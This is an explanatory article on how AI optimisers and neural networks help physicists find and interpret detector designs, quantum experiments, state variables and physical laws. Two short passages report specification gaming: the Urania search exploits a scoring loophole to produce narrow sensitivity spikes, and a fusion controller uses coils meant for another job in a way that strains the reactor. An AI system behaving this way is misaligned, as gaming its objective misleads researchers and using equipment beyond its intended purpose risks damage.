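Urania, the search program, kept a pool of thousands of designs and improved about a thousand of them at a time. For each, it estimated how changing every adjustable number would affect the score, then adjusted the numbers to improve it. It picked good designs more often than bad ones and added a little random noise, so that it would not get stuck on a mediocre design that every small change made worse. The score was essentially the average of log S(f) over 100 frequencies, where S(f) is the weakest wave that the detector can pick up at frequency f. Lower scores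 were better, and designs that put too much light on a mirror or light detector were penalized. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and the scores improved in sudden jumps as the program found new strategies.

When the team tested fewer frequencies, Urania produced designs with narrow spikes of sensitivity at those frequencies. A physicist who tried to explain one of these designs would have been explaining how a loophole in the scoring favored it.

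For a fair comparison, the team also optimised all of Voyager's adjustable parameters, more than 50 in total, for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Better designs found | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
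| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59, the number of designs in the paper's chart of its public catalogue, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, although the number in the text is 50. The average gains are smaller than the largest ones, 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron stars. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it travels, so a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect sources 4.1 times as far away and covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space.

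These figures come from simulations that mostly leave out heat and ground vibrations. Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, gave a more modest estimate for the existing detector. He told Quanta Magazine he thought it would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the AI found.

### Taking a detector apart

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs looked like "alien things" and were too complicated for people to understand. The team began by removing any parts they could. They set the transmission of each mirror or beam splitter to its highest or lowest value and reran the simulation. If the sensitivity hardly changed, they kept the new setting, since that component was doing nothing important. They tested the spaces between components in the same way. This automatic step usually removed most of the lasers and sources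 of squeezed light, which has less quantum noise in one property and more in another.

Next, they replaced complicated parts with simple ones that did the same job. If a region of the grid supplied light but carried almost none of the signal, they replaced it with a laser. Some pairs of mirrors only delayed the light slightly, so they replaced each pair with a single mirror. They also shortened long cavities, in which light bounces between mirrors, and increased the number of bounces to compensate. Then they optimised the remaining numbers again.

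The general-purpose design was now small enough to compare with known schemes. It had two arms in an L, like LIGO, but two lasers fed the arms from their far ends, while LIGO sends one laser beam through a central beam splitter. This arrangement has practical advantages, such as needing less powerful lasers, and resembles a proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders. To test whether it explained the better performance, the team replaced it with Voyager's. The detector responded to gravitational waves in the same way as before, so the arrangement was not the source of the unusual response. The team had to look at what happened to the light later in its path.

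There, between the arms and the detector, was a three-kilometre structure that Quanta Magazine describes as a ring. The paper calls it a filter cavity. It took the team months to understand its purpose, which has to do with the way light disturbs the mirrors. A laser's brightness fluctuates slightly, for unavoidable quantum reasons, and brighter light pushes harder on a mirror. When the mirror moves, it shifts the phase of the reflected light, meaning the position of its peaks and troughs. Gravitational waves show up in the phase too. If A and P are the fluctuations in the brightness and phase of the incoming light, and h is the signal, then in simplified form the outgoing light has

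A′ = A  
P′ = P + h − KA

where K measures how strongly the light pushes the mirrors. A detector that reads only P′ picks up the unwanted term KA. One that reads the combination P′ + KA′ gets P + h, because the two KA terms cancel. K is larger at low frequencies, so the detector needs a different combination at each frequency, and a suitable filter cavity provides it. Physicists call this variational readout. Quanta Magazine traces the underlying principles to Russian physicists who worked them out decades ago, and reports that nobody had pursued them experimentally.

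The design's resemblance to variational readout, a known scheme, didn't prove that it worked the same way, so the team tested it. If it did, fluctuations in brightness should barely reach the final measurement. The team added such fluctuations in the simulation, and very little came through at any frequency. Unlike the textbook scheme, the design also let a little light leak from the filter cavity back into the arms. When the team sealed the leak, the detector became 1.4 times less sensitive at 30 Hz. They attribute this to a weak "optical spring", in which the light's pressure on a mirror changes as the mirror moves and so acts like a spring.

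The supernova design sends the signal through a small cavity with mirrors of only 10 g, where the physicists suspected that an optical spring was amplifying it. To check, they made every mirror in the simulation infinitely heavy, so that light could not move any of them. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with ordinary masses than with infinite ones, while the noise was only slightly higher. This is good evidence that an optical spring amplifies the signal, from a test that could only be done in simulation.

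On the Caltech Experimental Gravity page *Generative Optical Design*, Adhikari's group explains the general-purpose design differently. The group credits a recycling arrangement inside the detector that widens the range of frequencies. The paper's account is more convincing because it reports what happened when the team changed the design.

### Designs that nobody has explained or built

The paper explains three designs in detail. Most of the others that the team examined also have the two-laser arrangement, so physicists understand at least that part of them. The rest of the catalogue has no comparable explanation. When the paper came out, Micah Hanks of the news site The Debrief reported that many of the tricks in the catalogue remained baffling.

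Even the three explanations apply to simplified designs. The neutron-star design, which the team found the least intuitive of the three, lost half its sensitivity when they simplified it, so their explanation doesn't account for all of the original's sensitivity.

Nobody has built any of the detectors, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, although the group suggests testing the main ideas of one in its 40 m laboratory. Krenn and colleagues found that the short cavities in the first simplified versions produced far too much thermal noise, so they required cavities at least 5 m long and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose design also needs better mirror coatings to show its full advantage at low frequencies. Keeping two separate lasers in step may be beyond current technology, but engineers could split the light of one laser instead. When the team made small random changes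 to all the components and then retuned the lasers, the detectors lost sensitivity but did not fail completely.

The explanations so far also depend on the simulator. Urania could exploit only effects in the simulator's equations, so the team could switch effects off until they found the one responsible. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran a search on real hardware, where a circuit could exploit effects that nobody had written down. He used simulated evolution to configure a chip whose cells a computer could rewire, and tested each candidate on the chip itself. The winning circuit could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, as intended, but some of the cells it relied on had no apparent connection to the output. When Thompson disabled them, the circuit worked less well, which showed that the cells mattered but not why. They may have influenced their neighbours through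 the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields, which the circuit diagram does not show. The circuit also did worse on a different part of the same chip, so it must have depended on details of the original cells.

Examining an AI's solution can also reveal a requirement that nobody thought to specify. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI controller that learned to keep the hot plasma in a fusion reactor stable, partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were surprised that this worked at all, but they knew it put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor and might break it, so they asked for it not to happen again. The researchers then retrained the controller without those coils.

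In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) sped up the search for detectors by training a neural network to imitate the simulator. For a 3×3 grid, they reached a given sensitivity in about three and a half hours, compared with more than 32 hours using the simulator alone. The network is itself opaque, but the team checks its proposals with the original simulator, so an error in the network can waste time without producing a false result. The faster search does not shorten the months of human work that follow, and it could leave physicists with more unexplained designs.

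### Programs that contain the pattern

A physicist who has simplified one design still has to work out how to extend it to larger cases. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Arlt, Duan and colleagues trained a language model to write a short program that generates a family of designs. They compare it to a program for drawing regular polygons, which moves forward, turns by 360°/N and repeats this N times. Anyone who reads those few lines can see how to draw a polygon with any number of sides.

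It is easy to calculate which quantum state an experiment produces, but hard to find an experiment that produces a given state. The researchers therefore generated 56 million random examples, each pairing a program with the calculated states that its experiments produce at three different sizes. They then trained a transformer to predict the program from the three states. To test the model, they chose 20 families of states that interest physicists and gave it the first three members of each, with four, six and eight photons.

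For six families, the model's best program also gave the right states for ten and twelve photons. Physicists already had general rules for four of these families, but the rules for the other two were new. One is for states in which no two neighbouring spins point up, and the other is for a well-known model of a magnetic chain.

A readable rule can lead to a proof that it always works, which success at two larger sizes does not provide. For the family |00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩, one rule is to arrange the photon paths in a ring and join neighbours with lines of alternating colour. The four-path graph above is the smallest example. A ring with an even number of points has exactly two perfect matchings, one for each colour, so the rule works for any even number of photons.

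For another six families, the programs matched the three given states and then diverged from the intended pattern. Three examples don't determine how a series continues, which is the same problem as with Earth's orbit and the two force laws. One of these programs also added crystals that had no effect on the state, so even readable code may need simplifying. The model failed on the remaining eight families, some of which may have no solution with the number of photons the researchers allowed.

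Krenn's group published the work in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* suggests using the method in materials science and engineering too. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports that the model also found a completely different construction for a family that physicists had already solved. But the model doesn't check its own answers, so the researchers have to simulate every design. As of April 2026, nobody had carried out the new experiments in a laboratory.

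The code shows which crystals repeat as the experiment grows, but physicists still need the graphs, or some other theory of how photons interfere, to explain why that repetition produces the right state. Krenn's group has also built AI-Mandel (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025), which uses language models to propose ideas in quantum physics, such as new variations of teleportation, and turn them into designs. Because each design begins with a physical idea, physicists at least have a proposed explanation, which they can test by changing the design.

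## Can a law be read off a trained network?

Physicists have read laws off trained networks, but mainly when they built the network so that one part of it had to represent the quantity they were looking for. An ordinary network usually has no single part that corresponds to a mass or a force, so physicists usually can't study it as they did the detector designs, by removing one mirror and seeing what changed.

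Researchers make it easier to read a law off a network by restricting the network before they train it. They can make it predict a system from only a few latent variables. They can build it out of pairwise forces, so that one part has to compute the force between two bodies. Or they can choose its mathematical operations so that they can later rewrite the whole network as a list of interactions between the parts of the system.

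### Four variables from a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find out from video alone how many quantities describe a moving object, and what they are. A colour frame of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum. Their neural network received two frames in a row, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and learned to predict the next two. Between input and output, it had to compress the frames into a much shorter list of numbers, such as 64.

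Shortening the list until the predictions failed did not reveal how many variables were needed to describe the system, because the predictions failed while the list was still much longer than that. So the team estimated the number of variables from geometry. Each moment of the video becomes a point in a space with 64 dimensions. If two quantities describe the system, the points lie on a surface, perhaps a crumpled one, and the number of points within a small distance r of any point grows as r². If d quantities describe it, the number grows as rᵈ. Doubling r therefore takes in 4 times as many points for two quantities and 16 times as many for four. After estimating d, the team trained another network to compress the 64 numbers into d variables.

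A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from the end of another, needs four variables, which are the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program's answer was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did most of the work, thought this was close enough. The researchers rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, so 4.7 became 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5. The researchers supplied this piece of physics themselves, and although it makes sense for swinging arms, it is harder to justify for the flames of a fireplace. The program returned 24 variables for the flames, 8 for a lava lamp and 8 for an "air dancer", the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships, but nobody knows the right number for any of the three.

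Forecasts that passed through the four variables stayed stable, while those that passed through 64 or 8,192 numbers soon turned into a blur or an empty background. But the team couldn't identify all four variables. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations of known quantities, and found no good match.

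The four variables still contained information about the velocities, though it was rather imprecise and mixed in with other information. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate the usual quantities from all four variables together, using the right answers for 30% of the data. It recovered the two angles with errors of about 10° and the angular velocities with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. Separating the quantities this way requires already knowing which ones to look for.

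### Why a correct model may be unreadable

Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but not the same variables. A pendulum with small swings shows why. Let x be its angle and y its angular velocity, in units that make the equations as simple as possible:

x′ = y  
y′ = −x

Now describe the same pendulum by u = x + y³ and v = y. This loses nothing, since anyone can get the angle back from x = u − v³. In the new variables, the motion obeys

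u′ = v − 3v²(u − v³)  
v′ = v³ − u

Few people would recognise a pendulum in these equations, but they give exactly the same predictions, so testing the predictions cannot show that x and y are a better choice than u and v. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and training a network only to predict does not steer it towards the one in the textbooks.

Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as a sensible alternative to the textbook variables for the pendulum, although strictly the two energies don't show which side the weight is on or which way it is moving. Lipson wonders whether some phenomena only look complicated because people describe them with the wrong variables. That may be true, but physicists can't do much with better variables until they can interpret them.

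Some properties are the same whichever variables the network uses, including the number of variables and the system's resting point. For u and v, the resting point is still where both are zero. Close to that point, the cubed and higher terms are negligible, and the equations reduce to u′ = v and v′ = −u, which describe the original oscillator with its original frequency. A physicist can therefore find a system's resting points and natural frequencies from a network without knowing what its variables mean.

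### Smoother variables and simpler equations

Boyuan Chen, who led the video study, later took this route with his group at Duke University. The earlier variables often jumped from one frame to the next, which makes calculus impossible, so Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, penalised the network for jumps. They also pushed it to spread its variables out, since otherwise it could avoid jumps by squeezing them into a tiny region. Another network then learned how fast the variables change at every point.

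The system is at rest where that rate is zero. The team found the pendulum's resting position this way, estimated natural frequencies, and detected chaos in the double pendulum. Three variables were enough for a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which agrees with earlier mathematical work. Huang and colleagues regard such results as an initial guide and want people to verify and mathematically justify them.

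Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, tried to get variables that people would recognise. They assumed that people prefer variables that describe the system accurately, obey simple equations and change smoothly, and they trained a network to satisfy all three criteria. Its variables resembled the textbook ones more than the 2022 method's did. Its estimates of how many variables a system needs also tended to be closer to the right number, for systems where physicists know that number. But smoothness only narrows the choice, since u and v change smoothly too. The researchers could also measure the match only for systems whose textbook variables they already knew.

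*Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) criticises the original variables as uninterpretable and builds in more physics, such as the link between a position and its rate of change. The resulting variables follow the two arms of the double pendulum smoothly. This is a clear improvement, but it came from supplying more of what the network was meant to discover.

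The Duke group's paper of December 2025 in the journal npj Complexity takes another approach, looking for variables that obey a readable law even if the variables themselves are obscure. In the preprint, Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, build on a result from 1931. Bernard Koopman showed that new variables can make a nonlinear system linear, meaning that each rate of change is just a sum of the variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The catch is that this may take infinitely many variables. Sometimes one extra is enough. Take

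x′ = −x  
y′ = −y + x²

The x² makes the system nonlinear. But treating x² as a third variable, z, gives z′ = −2z and y′ = −y + z, and all three equations are then linear. The solutions of linear equations are made of simple parts that typically grow, decay or oscillate at fixed rates, which a physicist can calculate from the coefficients.

The group's network turns measurements into latent variables that must obey linear equations. The researchers try different numbers of variables and keep the smallest number that still predicts well. They needed three for a single pendulum and three for a well-known oscillating circuit, which earlier linear models had described with 20 to 100. They needed six for a particle that can settle in either of two dips, where earlier models had used 21 to 1,000. One part of the six-variable solution hardly changes as the particle moves, and its value shows which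 dip the particle will end up in. *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025), an article from Duke's Pratt School of Engineering, quotes Chen as saying that compact linear models connect naturally to existing theories.

That is fair for frequencies and resting points but less so for the variables, because a neural network still calculates them from the measurements. A physicist may be able to read z′ = −2z without having any formula for z. The double pendulum also remains a problem, because linear models are poorly suited to its chaotic motion and no number of variables stood out as the right one. Since Moore and colleagues worked from measured motion instead of video, their paper doesn't identify the two mystery variables of 2022.

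### A network made of forces

For planets and other systems of separate bodies, researchers can give the network a structure that physicists know from mechanics. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) uses a graph network, which treats a system as points joined by lines. The network computes a "message" along each line and adds up the messages that arrive at each point, much as mechanics adds up the forces that other bodies exert on each body. With the right design, the messages correspond to forces.

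Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied this design to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used NASA's data on the motion of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour steps from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and tested on the last three. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a neural network received the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body, and returned a force.

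The researchers built the rest of the program from Newton's mechanics. It required the forces that two bodies exert on each other to be equal and opposite. It added up the forces on each body and divided the total by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. This is F = ma, so the number had to act as a mass. Training adjusted the network and the masses together until the accelerations matched those in the data. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would treat all directions alike.

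The result was decent, but the masses were off by 9.1% on average and the predicted orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. The team then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that reproduced the network's forces.

### How symbolic regression chooses a formula

The search builds formulas from the four arithmetic operations, constants and the quantities that the network received. It alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. Adding terms to a formula can always make it fit at least as well, so the program needs a way to decide when a better fit justifies a longer formula. Suppose it has data on a 1 m pendulum released from angles of up to 60° and has found three candidates for the period in seconds. Here θ is the starting angle in radians, and the length counts every constant, operation and appearance of θ.

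| Formula | Length | Error at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 2.006 | 1 | 0.147 s |
| 2.006 + 0.1254θ² | 7 | 0.009 s |
| 2.006 + 0.1254θ² + 0.0072θ⁴ | 17 | 0.001 s |

Going from the shortest formula to the middle one adds six symbols and removes 0.138 s of error, or 0.023 s per symbol. The next ten symbols remove only 0.008 s, less than 0.001 s each. PySR, the program that Lemos and colleagues used, scores formulas in roughly this way, dividing the gain in accuracy by the added length, so it would choose the middle one. That is the right choice if the stopwatch is accurate only to 0.01 s, because the data aren't precise enough to justify another term. With a better stopwatch, it would be a mistake to leave out the θ⁴ term, which is real. Lemos and colleagues accept that other ways of scoring are possible, and treat the program's output as candidates for further testing.

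For the solar system, PySR tried more than 100 million formulas on 500 of the network's forces. The one with the best score was Newton's law, a force of

F = GM₁M₂/r²

along the line between the two bodies. The team then put the formula in the network's place and fitted the masses again, and the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, since a formula this short can't copy all of the network's small errors. The masses of bodies that barely affect the others remained uncertain. Mercury and Venus, for instance, have no moons, and a planet's own mass cancels out of its own acceleration.

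Training a network first is much faster than searching for a formula in the orbits directly. Ten symbols make a trillion strings of length 12, and a direct search would also have to deal with the unknown masses. After training, the search has to match only one small function.

The network from which Vafa and colleagues got five wrong formulas had no part designed to compute a force. The network in the solar-system study was built with pairwise forces, two of Newton's three laws of motion and the assumption that all directions are alike, so it only had to learn how the force depends on two masses and the distance between them. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. They also point out that the formula, unlike the network, applies to whole galaxies, although physicists know this from other evidence, not from the fit to 31 bodies.

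*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes a case in which nobody knew the formula beforehand. Researchers applied the same approach to a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of the mass of the universe, and found a formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is.

### Unequal forces in a dusty plasma

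*Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) used pairwise forces to study a real experiment whose exact law nobody knew. The experiment used a dusty plasma, which is a gas of ions and electrons with small solid particles floating in it. At Emory University, the team floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, in an argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions.

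The team trained three small networks together. One computed the force between two particles from their horizontal separation, heights and sizes. Another computed the push of the surroundings from a particle's position and size, and a third computed the drag of the gas from the particle's size alone. The three contributions had to add up to the particle's horizontal acceleration. The team didn't know the particles' masses, so they used each particle's average height as a stand-in for size, since heavier particles float lower.

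On test data, R² was above 0.99 in all five experiments, but that shows only that the networks got the total force right. They could still have put too much of it into drag and too little into repulsion. The team therefore worked out the particles' masses in two ways. First, a known law relates the drag on a sphere to its diameter, which gives its mass. Second, two particles at the same height push each other equally hard, so the ratio of their resulting accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. The two sets of masses agreed closely, which is much better evidence than the R² that the networks had separated the forces correctly.

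When two particles were at different heights, the forces between them were unequal. For one nearly identical pair at close range, the force on one particle was about twice the force on the other. With a larger difference in height, one of the forces became attractive. Theorists had expected this, because ions stream down past each particle and leave a wake below it that pulls on its neighbours. Newton's third law still holds once the ions are included. If the team had required the forces between particles to be equal and opposite, as Lemos and colleagues did, their network could not have shown the difference.

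The measurements also contradicted two common assumptions. In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter and therefore to the cube root of its mass, so a particle with eight times the mass has twice the charge. Yu and colleagues found powers between 0.30 and 0.80 instead of 1/3, and the power rose with the gas pressure. At 0.80, eight times the mass means 5.3 times the charge. The team has no explanation for this. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the most obvious candidate, but they should make the power smaller than 1/3. Theorists also usually assume that the screening length, which describes how quickly the plasma weakens the repulsion with distance, depends only on the plasma. In the measurements, it varied almost threefold between pairs and was longer for larger particles.

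To get these figures, the team fitted a textbook formula to the network's forces, but the fit was imperfect. They therefore ran the same analysis on simulated particles that obeyed the cube-root rule and had a fixed screening length. The analysis recovered the charges well, so the unexpected powers in the experiment are probably real. But adding wakes to the simulation shortened the apparent screening length by 35%. This makes the finding about charge firmer than the finding that the screening length varies, which may partly reflect the wakes.

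### Rewriting a network as interactions

Pairwise forces leave out any effect that needs three or more parts of a system at once. *Learning Interacting Theories from Data* (Merger, René and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for recovering these effects as well, based on the link between energy and probability. At a fixed temperature, a system spends more time in low-energy states. The logarithm of a state's probability is, apart from a constant, minus its energy divided by the temperature. A network that has learned how often each state occurs has therefore in effect learned the energy, including all the interactions.

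The team chose the network's arithmetic so that they could calculate those interactions exactly. In a minimal version, the network turns two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂, into

z₁ = x₁  
z₂ = x₂ + cx₁²

and training adjusts c until z₁ and z₂ look like independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. The logarithm of their probability is then −½(z₁² + z₂²) plus a constant. Putting x₁ and x₂ back in gives

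−½x₁² − ½x₂² − cx₁²x₂ − ½c²x₁⁴

The third term contains both quantities, so it is an interaction between them with strength c. The real networks stack several steps like this one, and the researchers worked out rules for tracking every coefficient from step to step.

This also avoids the problem of equivalent variables. Rotating z₁ and z₂ into each other changes the network's parameters but leaves z₁² + z₂² unchanged, so many different networks contain the same interactions. To test this, the team generated 100,000 samples from a network with known interactions and trained a second network on them. The second network had the same interactions as the first, even though its parameters were different. When trained on only 1,000 samples, it got the three-way and four-way interactions wrong.

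So far, this evidence comes only from simulated data. On a grid of 100 sites, the method recovered the links between neighbours and the outside influence on each site. It was less accurate on two terms that describe how strongly each site resists large values, and the errors in those terms partly cancelled out. A model with errors like these can reproduce the measured statistics quite well even though its constants are wrong. This version of the method also can't fully describe a system with more than one most likely state.

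A complete list of interactions may be too long to read. With 100 quantities and interactions of up to four at a time, there are about 4.6 million possible coefficients. Merger and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most important interactions, for instance by ignoring those between distant parts. People also still have to choose which quantities to measure, the step Chen and colleagues had tried to automate.

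### When a network gives two answers

Researchers studying distant planets discovered a general rule from a network's answers without looking inside it. When one star passes in front of another, its gravity bends the more distant star's light, making that star look brighter for a while. If the nearer star has a planet, the planet also briefly changes the brightness. Astronomers use these changes in brightness to work out the planet's mass and its separation from its star, but sometimes two separations fit the same observations.

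Astronomers had two explanations for such pairs. In the better-known one, a planet at separation s looks like one at 1/s, in units of a natural scale called the Einstein radius. Some published pairs didn't quite fit either explanation. Looking for a pattern would have required analysing a great many events, each of which normally takes hours or days on a computer cluster.

In *A Ubiquitous Unifying Degeneracy in Two-Body Microlensing Systems* (2021), Zhang, Gaudi and Bloom trained a network on 691,257 simulated events. It could then list the likely solutions for a new event in seconds. A second program found events whose solutions fell into separate groups. The team then used the exact equations to calculate the best solution in each group, so they didn't have to trust the network's precision. Most pairs of solutions that looked like cases of s and 1/s did not obey that rule exactly.

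To find out why, the astronomers went back to the equations. They compared two lenses with the same masses but different separations, s₁ and s₂, and mapped how much their effects on the brightness differed for every position of the background star. The difference vanished on a ring, which crossed the line through the star and planet at about

x = ½(s₁ − 1/s₁ + s₂ − 1/s₂)

If the background star crosses the line at that point, the two lenses are very hard to tell apart. The formula matches the old rule, s₁ = 1/s₂, only at x = 0. For a planet at 0.909, the old rule puts the partner at 1.1, but if the background star crosses at x = 0.05, the new formula puts it at 1.156.

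The formula also fitted 23 published events with two solutions. In each, the background star had crossed the line close to the predicted point, and the team could calculate one solution's separation from the other's. They did not prove the formula in this paper. The simplest argument for it treats x as the midpoint between two places where the planet's effect is strongest, but the formula still works at separations where those places have merged. The team suspects that the equations have a deeper symmetry that nobody has found.

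People didn't need to understand how the network reached its answers, and it stayed a black box throughout. It produced enough double answers for them to notice that the old rule was slightly wrong, and they had the exact equations to investigate with.

### What the right form makes possible, and what it hides

In these studies, researchers got a readable result when they already knew roughly what form it would take. Choosing that form in advance limited what they could find.

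| Study | What people built in | What they could read | What they could not have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, video | A small number of variables | The number of variables, and loosely two of the four | Very little was ruled out, so the variables could be almost any mixture |
| Lemos and colleagues, solar system | Pairwise forces and two of Newton's laws of motion | The law of gravity and the masses | Unequal forces, or forces that depend on speed |
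| Yu and colleagues, dusty plasma | Pairwise forces, surroundings and drag, with a size for each particle | Force curves, masses and charges | Forces that need three particles at once |
| Merger and colleagues, simulated data | Arithmetic that gives a polynomial | The strength of each interaction | An exact description of a system with several most likely states |
| Zhang, Gaudi and Bloom, planets | The known equations of gravitational lensing | Pairs of solutions, which led people to a formula | Effects missing from those equations |

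A wrong restriction can be hard to notice, because a flexible network may still fit the data fairly well. Physicists can check for this by training a second network without the restriction. In the plasma, for example, they could compare a network that allows unequal forces with one that doesn't. If the freer network predicts new data clearly better, the restriction was wrong. If both do equally well, the restriction is probably harmless under those conditions. However, the two networks would also do equally well if all the particles floated at the same height, and the test would then show nothing about the wakes.

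## Can a formula found in data be derived from known theory afterwards?

Sometimes it can. If physicists can write both the formula and the relevant theory as polynomial equations, a computer can often derive the formula from the theory. If the theory lacks one assumption, a program can often find it. So far, though, researchers have mainly tested these programs on laws that physicists already knew how to derive.

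A polynomial equation contains only sums and products of quantities, including whole-number powers. Take a cart of mass m that starts from rest and is under a steady push F. Its acceleration is a, and after a time t its speed is v. Theory supplies two axioms, which are equations that the derivation takes for granted:

F − ma = 0  
at − v = 0

Suppose that symbolic regression on measurements of F, t, m and v returns the formula Ft − mv = 0. Nobody measured the acceleration, so it can't appear in the formula. To see whether the formula follows from the axioms, multiply the first by t and the second by m, and add them:

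t(F − ma) + m(at − v) = Ft − mv

The terms containing *a* cancel. Both brackets on the left are zero, so the right-hand side must be zero too, and the formula follows. Mathematicians call removing a quantity this way "elimination". The derivation fails if friction holds the cart back, because *F* is then no longer equal to *ma*.

### Testing fitted formulas with a theorem prover

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021; final version 2023) pairs symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The system first finds formulas that fit the data, then tries to derive each one from a list of axioms.

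One test was Kepler's third law, which gives the orbital period p of two bodies from their masses and the distance d between them:

p² = 4π²d³ / G(m₁ + m₂)

None of the formulas the system found in the data could be derived from known theory. The best formula for pairs of stars, in rescaled units, was p = √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)). The true law has 1 in place of 0.9967, so this formula fails an exact test even though it fits the data very well.

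The researchers therefore also measured how far each formula was from the theory's predictions, including under conditions that nobody had observed. One formula for planets in three planetary systems was within 16% of the measured periods, but for some other masses and distances within the range of the data, its error was more than 550 times the correct period. Another formula, p = √(0.1319d³), matched the planets of our solar system to within 0.7%. Comparing it with theory over a tenfold wider range of masses showed that it was missing a dependence on mass. The pendulum formula T = 2.006√L also omitted a variable, gravity.

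The system proved a formula for how gas molecules stick to a surface. Regression had returned q = P/(0.00927P + 0.0759), where P is the gas pressure and q is the amount of gas on the surface. The researchers replaced the two numbers with unknown constants and asked whether any positive values would make the formula follow from the theory. The prover showed that such values exist. Of 14 formulas for two sets of measurements, it proved two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine. The researchers recognised two of those nine as forms of a known, more general law, so a prover's failure to finish is not evidence against a formula.

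The formula that the prover derived for the first set of measurements had almost three times the error of another formula with the same number of fitted constants. A physicist might still prefer the derived formula, particularly if the data are noisy. But the theory assumes that all the places where a molecule can stick are alike, and a poor fit could also mean that this assumption is wrong.

### Formulas that come with a certificate

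AI-Descartes uses theory only after it has generated formulas. AI-Hilbert, which Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) presented in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, uses data and theory together. *ERBench* (2026), a set of tests for programs that discover equations, describes this as the main difference between the two systems.

AI-Hilbert searches for multipliers, like t and m in the cart example, that combine the axioms into a formula that contains only measured quantities and fits the data. The multipliers serve as a certificate, since anyone can expand the brackets and check that the result is the formula.

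The program can also cope with a wrong axiom if it has some data. For Kepler's law, the researchers supplied five correct axioms and one wrong one, p²m₁ = 0.1319d³, a formula that AI-Descartes had found for planets. The formula leaves out the mass of the lighter body, which is negligible for a planet but not for a pair of stars. The program could use at most five of the six axioms and had measurements of four pairs of stars. It dropped the wrong axiom and returned Kepler's law.

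AI-Hilbert can also use theory in place of data, and it needs no measurements if it has a complete set of axioms. In a test on simulated data without noise, it needed 46 data points when one particular axiom was missing and 71 when it had no axioms. It also recovered all 17 laws in a comparison with four other programs, but the comparison was uneven because the others were given data but no theory.

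When an axiom is missing, the certificate may be only approximate. The multipliers then leave a remainder, which is only a clue to the missing assumption. Cornelio and colleagues had already noted that their own system lacked a step for finding such assumptions.

### Working back to a missing assumption

Abductive inference is reasoning back from an observation to an assumption that would explain it. A doctor does this when proposing a disease that would account for a patient's symptoms. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) automates it for polynomial equations.

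Suppose that physicists know F − ma = 0 and have found Ft − mv = 0 in their data, but don't know how acceleration is related to speed. Putting ma in place of F gives

m(at − v) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either m = 0 or at = v. The cart has mass, so the missing axiom must be at = v, even though nobody measured a. AI-Noether does the same for larger systems in three steps:

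1. It puts the known axioms and the formula into one list of equations and treats them all as true. Together they define a set of solutions, meaning every combination of values that satisfies all of them.
2. It splits this set into the simplest possible pieces, just as the solutions of xy = 0 split into those with x = 0 and those with y = 0. Each piece has its own list of equations. A missing axiom often appears in one of these lists, because the full derivation multiplies it by something else and the splitting separates the two.
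3. It adds each equation from the lists to the known axioms, one at a time, and eliminates every quantity that doesn't appear in the formula. If the formula comes out, the program returns that equation as a candidate for the missing axiom.

For Kepler's law, the researchers assumed circular orbits and used five axioms. The distances of the two bodies from their common centre of mass are d₁ and d₂, and d = d₁ + d₂. Time is measured in units that make the factor of 2π disappear.

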